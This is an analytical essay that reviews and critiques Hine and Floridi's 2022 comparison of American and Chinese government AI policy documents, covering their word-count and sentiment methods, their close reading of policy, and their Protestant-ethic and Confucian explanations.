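# Hine and Floridi's "Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics": the 2022 comparison of US and Chinese government AI policy

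## What the paper asked and what its word counts show

In *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, Hine and Floridi (2022) compared American and Chinese government documents setting out plans for AI. They concluded that both governments want to lead the world in AI and say it will serve "the people", but that the American documents rely on the individual and the market, while the Chinese ones put social stability and state guidance first. They traced this difference to each country's older ideas about technology and society, and argued that it still leaves room for dialogue.

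*AI & Society* published the article online in June 2022 and in its February 2024 issue. The article begins with a computer count of words, moves to a close reading of the documents, and ends with a philosophical explanation of the differences. Hine and Floridi put the count first to give the reading "a more objective grounding", and they later cite it several times as support.

The article seems to have grown out of Emmie Hine's master's thesis. Hine studied computer science and Chinese at Williams College, then took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute. Her thesis there compared American and Chinese AI governance policies, according to her ChinaFile biography. She finished the degree in August 2021, according to her curriculum vitae. The journal received the manuscript that November, and Hine and Floridi posted a preprint in January 2022.

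Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who then held posts at Oxford and Bologna, had already worked with Hine and others on two similar comparisons. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) contrasted a Chinese strategy centred on innovation with a European one centred on fundamental rights. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) compared the EU with the US. Neither paper compared the US with China. Hine and Floridi pointed out that researchers had studied the American and Chinese strategies separately, but had rarely compared the visions behind them and had hardly looked at the plans of Chinese provinces and cities.

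Hine and Floridi use "vision" to mean the picture of a desirable society with AI that a government's policy documents endorse, which the group calls a *Good AI Society*. The term goes back to a 2018 article by Corinne Cath, Floridi and others, who found no long-term picture of this kind in American, European or British policy. In their EU–US comparison, Roberts and colleagues define "good" through ethical pluralism. They argue that a valid vision needs certain basic values, probably including democracy, justice, privacy and human rights, but that societies may interpret and rank these differently. They therefore reject both the idea that only one vision can be valid and the idea that nobody can judge between visions. They compare visions to the world's fifteen types of domestic electrical socket, which differ but have enough in common for adapters to work.

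A Good AI Society in this sense is a vision set out in policy documents. Counting the words in those documents is a reasonable way to study the vision, but it is poor evidence of what a government does, because a government can publish one vision and fund another.

### The documents

Hine and Floridi collected 16 American documents. Three date from Barack Obama's last year in office, ten from Donald Trump's first term and one, the Advancing American AI Act, from Joe Biden's presidency. The other two, which span the Trump and Biden presidencies, are the final report and its executive summary from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. The documents include research plans, two executive orders, a Pentagon strategy, a memo on regulation, a House resolution and two acts or bills.

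The Chinese side has four national documents: the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, the national AI strategy; the Three-Year Action Plan, which a ministry issued soon afterwards to carry out the strategy; a white paper on AI standards; and excerpts from the 2021 Five-Year Plan. The authors also added 28 plans from provinces, autonomous regions and cities.

Hine and Floridi found the national documents through a literature review. For the provinces, they searched Google for each province's name together with the Chinese for "new generation artificial intelligence", and the lower-level plans turned up "largely incidentally" in the same searches. The search phrase comes from the title of the national strategy, so the method favoured local plans that echo the national one. This matters because they then measured how closely local plans echo the national ones.

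The American set is also uneven. It counts the security commission twice, and one of the Trump documents is a 2019 update of an Obama research plan that is also in the set. Only one document is wholly from Biden's time, so the word counts provide little evidence about Biden.

Hine and Floridi asked how American and Chinese national documents compare in sentiment and focus, how Chinese local plans compare with national ones, and how American documents changed over time.

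### Top words

To find out what each document concentrates on, Hine and Floridi used tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a score that is high for a word frequent in one document and rare in the rest of the collection. Karen Spärck Jones introduced it in 1972 under the name "term specificity", according to Programming Historian's *analyzing documents with tfidf*. For the American documents the authors worked with NLTK, a free Python library, whose source code contains this formula:

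tf-idf = (occurrences of the word in the document ÷ length of the document in words) × log (number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

If a 10,000-word document in a collection of 16 contains "diversity" 50 times, and three other documents also use the word, its score is 0.005 × log(16/4), or about 0.007. If the same document contains "technology" 200 times, but all the others use it too, the score for "technology" is 0.02 × log(16/16), which is zero.

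Hine and Floridi listed the 20 highest-scoring words of each document and removed garbled text left over from PDF files. The 16 American lists contained 206 different words, and the four Chinese national lists contained 53. Seven words appeared in at least 75% of the Chinese documents, but no word appeared in that many of the American ones. Hine and Floridi concluded that the American documents are broader in focus and the Chinese ones more consistent.

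The totals of 206 and 53 cannot support this by themselves, since one set has four times as many documents. Per document the figures are 12.9 and 13.25, which Hine and Floridi call similar. But the average is also biased, in China's favour, because words repeat more as a collection grows, so a large set tends to add fewer new words per document than a small one. Four of the 16 American documents drawn at random would contain, on average, at least 51 or 52 different words, and probably many more. The American set may well be the broader one. Counting the different words in such groups of four would settle it, but Hine and Floridi report no such test.

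The 75% threshold has a similar problem. Hine and Floridi do not specify which Chinese documents they mean, but their previous sentence is about the four national ones. If they mean those, a word must appear in at least three of four lists for China and at least twelve of sixteen for the US. A word with an even chance of making any one list would meet the Chinese threshold about 31% of the time and the American one less than 4% of the time, a roughly eightfold difference due to chance alone.

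The software may have skewed the result further. For the Chinese documents, Hine and Floridi used *jieba*, a library that splits Chinese text into words. Its keyword function returns 20 words by default, the number they took, and weights words by a ready-made frequency file unless the user replaces it. A word common to every Chinese AI plan can still score high under that method. Under the NLTK formula, a word found in 12 of 16 documents gets a weight of 0.29, against 2.77 for a word found in only one. If Hine and Floridi used both tools in their standard form, the American calculation gave low weights to the shared words whose absence they then reported.

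It is unclear whether Hine and Floridi used the plain formula. Their published list of significant words includes "artificial" and "intelligence", which surely occur in all 16 American documents and would score zero under that formula. Either those words came from the Chinese documents, or Hine and Floridi calculated the American scores another way.

The consistency finding is plausible but unproven. Four documents from one ruling party, two of them a strategy and its action plan, ought to resemble each other more than 16 from three administrations, Congress, the Pentagon and an advisory commission. The separate description of each set is better supported. The Chinese lists lean towards "innovation" (*chuangxin*) and words for industry and applied technology, and the local plans do so even more.

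### Emotion scores

Sentiment analysis uses software to score how positive or negative a text is and how much emotion it contains. Hine and Floridi used a commercial Google service that returns two numbers. Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* explains that the *score* runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), while the *magnitude* starts at zero and has no upper limit, because every emotional expression adds to it. Google's example is the Gettysburg Address, which has a score of 0.2 and a magnitude of 3.6, meaning it is slightly positive and rather emotional for such a short text.

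Hine and Floridi report that, by this measure, the American documents are "more balanced" and "more densely emotional", while the Chinese national ones are largely positive. They connect the American result to rhetorical flourishes in Trump's executive documents.

Hine and Floridi print none of the scores, though, which makes the claim hard to assess. Google Cloud warns that magnitude usually grows with the length of the document. The word "densely" suggests that they divided by length, but they do not describe doing so. This matters because their percentages imply that the security commission's full report runs to about 250,000 words and the Chinese white paper on standards to about 32,000. A balanced score is also ambiguous, because it can come from a flat text or from one in which strong praise and strong alarm cancel out.

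A score of 0.3 also may not mean the same for a Chinese text as for an English one, and a plan full of targets and achievements will read as positive in any language. Running the software on both the Chinese documents and their English translations would have shown how much of the gap comes from the language. Because the paper gives neither that check nor the scores themselves, a reader loses little by leaving this result out.

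### Mentions of the rival

The security commission's full report mentions China 205 times. The four Chinese national documents together mention America 8 times, all in the white paper on standards. Hine and Floridi took this as a sign that competition with China underlies the American documents, and that the Chinese ones lack the corresponding rhetoric.

They also give each count as a share of all words, and the shares make the contrast look rather different.

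| Document | Mentions of the other country | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Security commission, executive summary (2021) | 6 | 19.0 |
| Security commission, full report (2021) | 205 | 8.1 |
| Chinese white paper on AI standards | 8 | 2.5 |
| Obama report on automation and the economy (2016) | 3 | 1.3 |

A gap of 205 to 8 shrinks to roughly three to one between the two documents concerned. The Chinese white paper even names America about twice as often, for its length, as the Obama report names China. (The other three Chinese documents, at zero, would of course pull the Chinese average down.)

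More importantly, the large numbers come from one commission's report, which tops the table. Congress wanted the commission to consider national security, and the report's subject is rivals. The Chinese set contains no report from a military or security body, so the comparison puts an American defence study beside Chinese industrial plans and a paper on technical standards. Hine and Floridi later remark that Trump's documents do not name China as the competitor.

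The context of the mentions is better evidence than their number. The commission writes that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. The Chinese white paper mentions America mostly alongside the EU or Japan, or as the home of one standards institute among several, and the only two local plans to mention America do so because of a medical centre in Cleveland and a university in Utah. It is fair to conclude that China's published AI plans up to 2021 did not describe America as an enemy, but their authors may still have had one in mind, since the New Generation Plan aims at world leadership by 2030. Studying how each government sees the other takes far more text than this. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition (2026)*, for instance, draws on more than 100,000 Chinese and American documents, which a language model classified by how each side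 characterised the other.

### Copied passages in local plans

For the second question, Hine and Floridi compared the 28 local plans with the national Three-Year Action Plan. A program searched for passages in which at least 70% of the characters matched the Action Plan. It found 544 matches of four characters or more, of which 126 were just the phrase "by 2020". The other 418 average about 15 per local plan.

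Four characters is a low threshold in Chinese, where the term for "artificial intelligence" alone has four. The 418 matches therefore include section headings and slogans as well as whole paragraphs, as Hine and Floridi acknowledge, and the total is a weak measure of copying. The long passages are stronger evidence. Shenzhen and Nansha reproduce an entire section on healthcare research, and Guangzhou and Hubei do the same with one on new industrial ecosystems. Those cases don't depend on the choice of threshold or search terms, and they are probably the most solid finding in the quantitative part.

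Hine and Floridi suggest that some local plans that repeat the national plan's wording may be a "box-ticking exercise" to show loyalty to the Party. That may be true, but a local government that intends to carry out the national plan also has good reason to repeat its wording, and so does an official in a hurry. The copying shows that the local plans depend on the national one, but not whether anyone meant to act on them. Hine and Floridi also ran no such comparison on the American side, though they noticed that Trump's second executive order on AI reads "remarkably similar" to the first.

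### Changes between American administrations

To see how American language changed, Hine and Floridi took the most frequent top words, added some from the Chinese lists, and compared each word's share of the text in different documents. They used a z-test, which measures whether a gap between two shares is larger than chance would normally produce. In its usual form, with shares p₁ and p₂ in texts of n₁ and n₂ words, and p as the share in both texts combined:

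z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If "leadership" occurs 20 times in one 10,000-word text and 40 times in another, the absolute value of z is about 2.6. This is above 1.96, so the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Hine and Floridi compared an Obama research plan with two Trump-era documents based on it. "American", "leadership" and "partnerships" became significantly more frequent in both. One document also used "federal", "partnership" and "economy" more, and the other used "R&D" and "innovation" more. Several technical words became less frequent, including "AI", "internet" and "system" in one document and "research", "development" and "technology" in the other. The authors concede that some of these changes are trivial, since a writer who switches to "R&D" will use "research" and "development" less.

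The published word list has 95 entries, or 93 without the repeats of "economy" and "develop". "Chair", "omb" and "coordinates" look like leftovers from title pages, and "wisdom" and "scene" like literal translations of the Chinese for "smart" and "application scenario". With 93 tests and a 5% limit, four or five words should come out as significant in every comparison even if nothing has changed. Hine and Floridi mention no correction for this. The simplest one divides the limit by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for z to about 3.5, and the invented "leadership" example above would not reach it. The formula also doesn't allow for words coming in clusters, as they do when a document that names a programme once names it again.

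Even so, the rise in "American" and "leadership" is probably real. A word is much less likely to increase by chance in both Trump documents than in one. Among 93 words, we would expect well under one to increase in both by chance, but three did. Both comparisons use the same Obama plan, so they are not fully independent, but three is still a lot. The increase doesn't show that the words are "rhetorically bombastic", as Hine and Floridi call them, and "partnerships" is hardly bombastic at all. Trump's order of February 2019, which founded the American AI Initiative, was titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", so later documents could contain both "American" and "leadership" simply because they cite it.

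The claims about ethics have much weaker support. Hine and Floridi compared Trump's 2019 order with two congressional documents from the same period, found more ethics-related terms and fewer flourishes in the congressional documents, and inferred a disconnect between the executive branch's rhetoric and Congress's actions. Yet the published word list doesn't include "ethics", "bias" or "fairness". It does include "privacy", "diversity", "responsible" and "safety", which may be the terms they meant. The list could also be incomplete, because it omits "federal", one of the words reported as rising. A more basic objection is that the collection has only two congressional texts from Trump's term, and one is a House resolution supporting guidelines for ethical AI, which would use ethics-related terms whatever the rest of Congress thought.

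Hine and Floridi write that their analysis "showed a significant decrease in use of ethics-focused terms" from Obama to Trump, but their results section reports no such decrease. The words it lists as declining are all technical, and its one finding on ethics compares two branches of government under the same president. The close reading may still support the claim, but the published counts do not. The same goes for a later remark that, according to the quantitative analysis, Democrats in Congress and the White House are more likely to stress ethics and diversity. The results include no comparison by party, and it is hard to see how they could, since the whole collection has only three congressional texts, one of them part of a bipartisan bill.

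## What the paper found in American and Chinese policy

The claim that ethics lost ground under Trump depends on the close reading, because the word counts do not show it. For that reading, Hine and Floridi go through American and then Chinese documents from 2016 to the autumn of 2021, asking what kind of society with AI each government wanted and who was supposed to benefit.

### Three American administrations

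American AI policy began in Obama's last months. Two reports of October 2016 surveyed the technology and set research priorities, and a third, in December, dealt with automation and jobs. All three called for more diversity in AI development, and one advocated AI made "by and for diverse populations". Private companies would lead, while the government would set the outer limits of use and pay for research that promised too little profit for companies to fund. Cath and colleagues criticised this plan in 2018 for relying too much on companies to regulate themselves. Hine and Floridi repeat the criticism but praise the emphasis on diversity. Obama left office a month after the third report, so his administration had little chance to act on the plan.

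Trump's government did little about AI for two years. In 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis urged Trump in a memo to adopt a national strategy, arguing that the US was not keeping pace with China. The strategy came in February 2019 with the White House's *Executive Order 13859*. It told agencies to prioritize AI research, open up federal data, lower barriers to the use of AI, train workers, and protect American technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Hine and Floridi suspect that Mattis's memo influenced the order but concede that this is hard to establish.

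Hine and Floridi describe Trump's policy as light regulation intended to support American leadership, and the documents support this description. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's progress report, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), argued that the federal government "cannot — and should not — be the primary driver" of innovation. But the same report mentions Trump's proposal to double non-defence spending on AI research within two years, so the government was less hands-off about funding than about regulation.

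The progress report also promises that the US, "together with like-minded allies", will shape AI "for the good of the American people". Hine and Floridi stress this sentence and infer from it that Washington expected its allies to put American goals before their own. That is a lot to conclude from one sentence, especially as the report's covering letter describes American AI as "for the benefit of all people".

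Hine and Floridi argue that the Trump administration turned trust into a means of getting AI used more widely. In 2019 an EU expert group and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each published principles for trustworthy AI that stressed human rights. The US endorsed the OECD's. In December 2020 Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), on trustworthy AI in federal agencies. Hine and Floridi point out that the word "trustworthy" occurs only in its title. The text instead calls for agencies to foster public trust, because the adoption of AI depends on it.

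The order supports this only in part. It links trust to adoption, but it also requires agencies to keep their AI accurate, safe, understandable to experts and regularly monitored, all of which would help AI deserve trust. Agencies must also publish lists of their AI uses, with some exceptions, and retire any that they cannot make comply with the order. Hine and Floridi object that the principles apply only "to the extent practicable", but among the nine principles that phrase limits only documentation and disclosure. A more serious weakness is that the order exempts defence and national security systems.

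Hine and Floridi find that ethics became less prominent under Trump but did not disappear. The 2019 order does not contain the words "ethics", "diversity", "bias" or "fairness". But a 2019 update of Obama's research plan expanded the passages on diversity, and the National AI Initiative Act, from the end of Trump's term, supported ethics fellowships and research into AI's social effects.

Hine and Floridi see in Biden's policy an open contest of values with China, closer work with allies and a return to ethics and diversity. They cite the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), submitted to Congress in March 2021. The commission called competition in AI a "values competition" that America should embrace, and named China as the competitor. It had fairly specific values in mind, since one chapter covers privacy, civil liberties and civil rights in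 national security uses of AI, according to NSCAI's *Key Considerations*. However, the commission predates Biden's presidency, so its report is weak evidence of what Biden wanted.

Biden's own actions are better evidence of his AI policy. His government kept many of Trump's export bans, added sanctions on seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, and held talks with Japan and South Korea about countering China's chip industry. In September 2021 it joined the EU in opposing "rights-violating systems of social scoring", which Hine and Floridi take to be aimed at China. A month later the White House science office called for an AI "bill of rights".

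### What "American values" meant

American policy documents from 2019 on repeatedly state that AI should respect "American values" or "our Nation's values". Hine and Floridi noticed that the meaning of the phrase kept changing, since privacy was sometimes one of the values and sometimes listed alongside them.

| Document | Wording or content | Is privacy one of the values? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859, February 2019 | "civil liberties, privacy, and American values" | Listed separately |
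| Progress report, February 2020 | "our Nation's values, including privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties" | Yes |
| Trump White House web page, archived version | Freedom, human rights, the rule of law, stable institutions, privacy, intellectual property, opportunity | Yes |
| Executive Order 13960, December 2020 | "privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, and American values" | Listed separately |
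| AI.gov, relaunched by Biden in May 2021 | The web page's list, plus civil rights and civil liberties | Yes |

Hine and Floridi conclude that under Trump, American values were "nebulous" and served mainly as a nationalistic rallying cry. Privacy is sometimes counted among those values and sometimes listed separately, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion. "Privacy, and American values" may be short for "privacy, and other American values", the wording in the introduction to the 2020 progress report. Privacy also got attention in that report, where IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 18 uses of the word in 36 pages.

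A stronger argument is that the 2019 order never defines "American values". Its definitions section covers only "artificial intelligence" and "open data". The order also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government. An agency would have had trouble working out what the phrase required of it beyond existing law.

Hine and Floridi welcome the list on Biden's AI.gov as a "long-overdue definition" and a solid basis for policy. But the archived Trump White House page also begins by calling the United States "a champion and defender of the core values of freedom" and continues with nearly the same list. Biden's version added civil rights and civil liberties, and a requirement that AI respect human rights and fundamental freedoms. Hine and Floridi note that AI.gov collects concepts from Trump's documents, and they quote the Trump list, but they do not mention how closely the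 two texts match. It is hard to see why the list should be a rallying cry under Trump and a solid basis for policy under Biden. Evidence that Biden's vision was more coherent would have to come from what his government did.

### China's national plans

China's government had mentioned AI in earlier plans, but as one technology among many. That changed after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. More than 280 million people in China watched live, according to Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, in *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper that Floridi co-wrote. In July 2017 the State Council, China's chief administrative body, issued the New Generation Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its goals in three stages:

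| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; world-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | First AI laws; ability to assess and control security risks |
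| 2030 | World-leading; the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

China's 2030 goal leaves unclear whether it wants to be the only leader in AI, since several countries can be "world-leading" but only one can be the primary centre. Hine and Floridi suggest at one point that China may not want sole leadership, but later write of its "hegemonic desires".

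The Chinese plans rarely name the United States, but the New Generation Plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and urges China to seize the initiative because the major developed countries are trying to do the same.

One of the four basic principles in China's plan is "market-dominant". Hine and Floridi quote the part that calls for better government planning and guidance, and conclude that the principle is quite different from the American reliance on free markets. But the first part of the principle requires officials to follow the rules of the market and let companies choose their technology. Obama's research plan also let companies lead, with the government in a supporting role, though China's government took on a much bigger role by setting output targets and favouring certain companies.

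The Chinese documents differ most from the American ones on stability. According to the New Generation Plan, AI could detect changes in "group cognition" early and so play "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability", but it could also destroy jobs, violate privacy and unsettle society. Hine and Floridi find the same balancing act in the 2021 Five-Year Plan, which uses the slogan *wen zhong qiu jin*. They prefer the translation "within stability, seek progress" to "seek progress while maintaining stability" because the Chinese phrase places progress inside stability. They trace the slogan to a 2011 conference on economic policy and contrast it with Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things".

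Hine and Floridi see harmony (*hexie*), the Confucian ideal of balancing differences, as another expression of this. The word appears in two sets of ethics principles from 2019. In the Beijing AI Principles, "harmony and cooperation" means cooperating on governance at every level from academic to international. In the national Governance Principles, "harmony and friendliness" means that AI should safeguard society's security, respect human rights and not be open to abuse. Hine and Floridi conclude that China seeks a harmonious balance between stability and innovation. The wording they quote from the two principles doesn't mention innovation, though, so the slogan in the Five-Year Plan supports that conclusion better. They also examine the components of the Chinese characters, such as "grain" and "mouth", but the origin of a character reveals little about what a committee meant by it in 2019.

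The draft rules on recommendation algorithms, from August 2021, are more concrete. They would forbid algorithms that upset the social order or that violate "good customs" by encouraging addiction or high spending. The government would also sort services into categories and regulate each accordingly. Hine and Floridi call this paternalistic, and it is, but a rule against addictive design also protects individual users, and a government could want one without valuing stability above all else.

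### How central goals reach the provinces

The State Council relies on other government bodies to carry out the New Generation Plan. Hine and Floridi explain this arrangement with "fragmented authoritarianism", a model of Chinese government that the political scientist Kenneth Lieberthal discussed in 1992. In this model, the centre sets broad goals, several central agencies share power, and local governments compete to carry the goals out.

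Roberts and colleagues describe the plan as a "wish list" that the central government promotes with incentives. Provincial leaders serve short terms and win promotion through economic performance, so they have good reason to take up whatever the central government favours. The city of Tianjin, for example, set up a $5 billion AI fund at about the time the plan appeared. The central government also chose "national champions", among them Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging, and offered them easier finance and an advantage in bidding for contracts. But nobody reviews local spending effectively, and local politicians expect the central government to bail out failed projects.

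Ideas also pass from local governments to Beijing. Zeng (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argued that the national plan was an upgrade of existing local initiatives, and that outsiders vastly exaggerate Beijing's ability to coordinate. One of Hine and Floridi's examples fits this argument. Guangdong's 2018 plan included work with Tencent on medical imaging, and they credit that work with producing a tool for diagnosing oesophageal cancer. But the news report they cite for the tool dates from 2017, so the province seems to have written an existing project into its plan.

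Competition between provinces encourages them to set high targets. Hine and Floridi, citing Zeng, report that the local targets for 2020 add up to more than double the national target of 150 billion RMB. One estimate put the core industry at 57 billion RMB in 2019, less than a fifth of the combined local targets.

Some of this gap may come from different definitions. Hunan reported that its core AI industry passed 10 billion RMB in 2020, a year early, and Hine and Floridi count this as a success. But that would be more than a sixth of the estimated national total for 2019, and Hunan is not among the top five places for state research funding. Hunan probably used a broader definition than whoever made the national estimate. Heilongjiang, a poorer province, aimed for 5 billion RMB by 2020. In a proposal, one of China's minor parties described shortages of research capacity, infrastructure and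 investment there, and Hine and Floridi think the province probably missed its goal.

Hine and Floridi argue that money and talent go mostly to places that are already rich. As evidence, they say that 71% of the projects of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed body that brings companies and officials together, are in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou. This appears to be a mistake, because in one of the two sources they cite, Luong and Arnold's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021), the 71% refers to the alliance's *members*. A company based in Beijing can run a project in Heilongjiang, so the figure doesn't show where the work or the money goes.

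AI funding in China is probably concentrated in a few rich places, as funding from the National Natural Science Foundation is. Beijing received nearly as much from the foundation as Jiangsu and Guangdong combined, and about three times as much as fifth-placed Hubei. But Hine and Floridi give no separate figure for AI, so the paper does not establish how concentrated AI funding is.

### What the two visions share

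The main similarity Hine and Floridi name is that each government wants to be "a (if not the) world leader in AI". In their conclusion, they add that both countries want to benefit their societies, and that the philosophies behind both countries' policies aim to serve "the people". They do not list any values that the two governments share. They recommend a dialogue to work out "concrete parameters of shared values", which implies that nobody has done so yet.

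The two governments name some of the same values but rank them differently. The American list of values includes "stability in our institutions", and the Chinese principles include human rights. In the American documents, individual rights and the market come first, and the government acts mainly where companies won't. In the Chinese documents, the state sets the direction and companies innovate within it, as long as society stays stable. Individual rights matter too, but they rank below the interests of society as a whole.

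Hine and Floridi take an example of this ranking from earlier work. They write that Chinese surveillance systems favour *recall* (the share of wanted people that a system finds) over *precision* (the share of flagged people who really are wanted). If 100 people in a city of a million are wanted, a system built for recall might find 95 of them and wrongly flag 1,000 others, while one built for precision might find 60 and wrongly flag 10. A government that chooses the first system accepts flagging 990 more innocent people in order to find 35 more wanted ones.

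Both governments also exclude some groups from "the people" their AI policies are meant to serve. Hine and Floridi suspect that Trump's "AI for the American People" did not mean all Americans, since the main documents paid so little attention to diversity. Biden's version included all Americans and America's allies, but not China. China's government excludes those the Communist Party regards as a threat, including the Uighurs of Xinjiang, whom it has profiled and detained with the help of AI. Hine and Floridi write that such oppression "does not serve humanity and must be condemned", and that tolerance for different values cannot justify it. They are right not to treat these exclusions as equivalent, because using AI to help imprison members of a group is a much greater wrong than neglecting the group in a policy document.

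### Stated policy and actual policy

Hine and Floridi suspect that some local Chinese plans were written just to meet a requirement, given the copied passages, inflated targets and scarcity of follow-up reports.

Later research suggests that at least some of the plans had real funding. Cheng (2025) found that local governments rely on financial support, not commands, to bring AI companies into line with the central government's goals. Taeihagh, in the *Journal of Contemporary China*, argues that China's progress in AI would have been impossible without the government's direct involvement. Together, these findings make it unlikely that the whole effort was a formality, though neither shows that the government was sincere about any particular plan.

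The contrast between American markets and Chinese state guidance is also less sharp in practice than in stated policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an early period of Chinese AI policy that combined state planning, heavy investment and "minimal regulation". Light regulation was thus not unique to Trump's America, and China's strict draft rules on algorithms came only near the end of the period Hine and Floridi studied. They also think the two governments were probably spending similar amounts on AI outside defence, although the headline of the article they cite is that China was probably spending more.

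The treatment of the Uighurs is the clearest example of how little policy documents can reveal. Hine and Floridi learned of it from newspapers, human rights groups and a tribunal, while the Chinese ethics principles they read call for respect for human rights.

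## Why the paper thinks the two countries differ, and whether they can agree

Hine and Floridi trace the differences between American and Chinese policy to ideas much older than AI. They choose the Protestant ethic and the technological sublime for the United States, and the Confucian ideal of harmony for China. They argue that current politics can explain only present relations between the two countries, while long-lived ideas about technology may also indicate how each government will behave later.

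### Work, awe and American policy

The German sociologist Max Weber set out the idea of a Protestant ethic in 1904 and 1905. Calvinists believed that God had already chosen whom to save and that nobody could know whom. They looked anxiously for a sign and came to treat hard work and worldly success as evidence of salvation. Their faith also condemned luxury, so they saved and reinvested what they earned. Weber argued that these habits helped modern capitalism to develop.

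The American historian David Nye developed the idea of the "technological sublime", a term he took from earlier scholars, including Perry Miller and Leo Marx. Philosophers had used "sublime" for the awe, mixed with fear, that people feel when they see a mountain or a storm. Nye argued in 1994 that Americans came to feel it when they saw railways, bridges and rockets, and that admiring these works together gave a diverse population a sense of national greatness.

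Hine and Floridi connect the Protestant ethic with reliance on markets and light regulation, because the ethic makes individuals responsible for their own success. They connect the sublime with the drive for American leadership in AI. They think it also helps explain why Trump's officials put domestic interests first, and why "American values" stayed vague, since the phrase was meant to stir national pride and could do so without a precise meaning.

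These ideas at best explain what stayed the same from Obama to Biden, such as confidence in private companies and in American leadership. They cannot explain why attention to diversity fell under Trump and rose under Biden, because American culture did not change and then change back within five years. Hine and Floridi suggest that Biden was broadening the sublime by working with allies, much as the railway and the telephone succeeded in America and then spread to the world. But if the sublime fits both Trump putting America first and Biden courting allies, it gives no reason to expect either approach.

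Hine and Floridi illustrate Biden's faith in American exceptionalism with a July 2021 speech in which he said that Americans could "truly outcompete anyone". The example is awkward because he was signing an order that told federal agencies to curb the power of dominant companies, which is not a hands-off policy.

Europe is another problem for the explanation. Weber wrote about European Protestants as much as American ones, and Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries all have strong Protestant traditions. Yet the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 is far stricter than any American federal law on AI. Weber also thought that the capitalism of his own day no longer needed religion. Hine and Floridi accept that both American ideas have moved away from their religious roots, but they cite only Weber and Nye, neither of whom wrote about AI policy, for the claim that these ideas still influence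 Americans.

### Harmony and Chinese policy

Hine and Floridi's account of the Chinese side relies mainly on a 2012 article about Confucian ethics and technology by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong. Confucians try to follow the *dao*, or "way", which combines what is right with what is good. They do so largely by fulfilling their roles in relationships such as those between ruler and subject or parent and child. Harmony is both the goal and the method. Wong describes it as a continuing process of "harmonisation" because the right balance depends on the situation. An ancient Chinese text compares harmony to a soup, which needs different ingredients.

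Hine and Floridi infer that in a Confucian Good AI Society the government, like a father traditionally governing a family, sets out a vision of harmony and stability that others work towards. They see this in the New Generation Plan, the draft rules on recommendation algorithms, and the Chinese state's freedom to collect personal data.

Hine and Floridi concede that the Communist Party is not simply Confucian. Confucians, in the account they quote, tried to adjust to the world rather than master it, while the Party wants to lead the world in AI. They should probably concede more. Fung and Etienne point out in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) that the reformers of China's May Fourth Movement of 1919 rejected Confucian values in favour of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy". Mao's government ran a campaign against Confucius in the 1970s, and later leaders brought back the ideal of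 a "harmonious society". Since the Party has both attacked and promoted Confucianism, the tradition looks more like something the Party uses than the cause of its policies.

Hine and Floridi write that Confucianism prevailed in China because it helped rulers govern a vast area with many local customs. If China's government still faces that task, the task itself could explain its AI policy, without any appeal to Confucianism.

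China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Harmony is one of the twelve values on the Party's official list, alongside others such as patriotism, freedom and the rule of law.

Other societies with a Confucian heritage have also chosen different policies. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and imposes no fines. South Korea's, passed in December 2024, places duties on "high-impact" systems, somewhat as the EU does. Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidelines. If Confucianism led governments to put stability first in AI policy, it should have had some similar effect in these countries.

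Cultural explanations like this have a poor record. Weber used much the same contrast, between Puritans who mastered the world and Confucians who adjusted to it, to explain why capitalism had not arisen in China. Later in the twentieth century, other scholars credited Confucianism with East Asia's rapid growth.

### Institutions and earlier internet rules

A simpler explanation is that each government regulates AI much as it already regulated the internet. One contributor to *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a ChinaFile discussion among specialists, argues this. China had gradually built a large body of rules to control online information and regulate online markets, and its rules on generative AI continue that work. The United States had left the internet mostly to companies, lawsuits and existing agencies, and has largely done the same with AI.

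Which agency writes the rules also matters. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment described the Cyberspace Administration of China as the clear leader in the country's AI governance, and online content controls as its core competency. An agency with that background will probably treat a chatbot as a source of content, regardless of its officials' views on Confucianism.

Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market* (2025), show how Chinese regulators reuse existing systems and rules. The government has issued identity cards since 1984 and gave them electronic functions in 2004, and online services now use them to check whether a user is a child. Regulators created an algorithm register for recommendation systems, then extended it to synthetic media and generative AI. Rules against "undesirable" content, such as gore and vulgarity, also come from earlier internet regulation.

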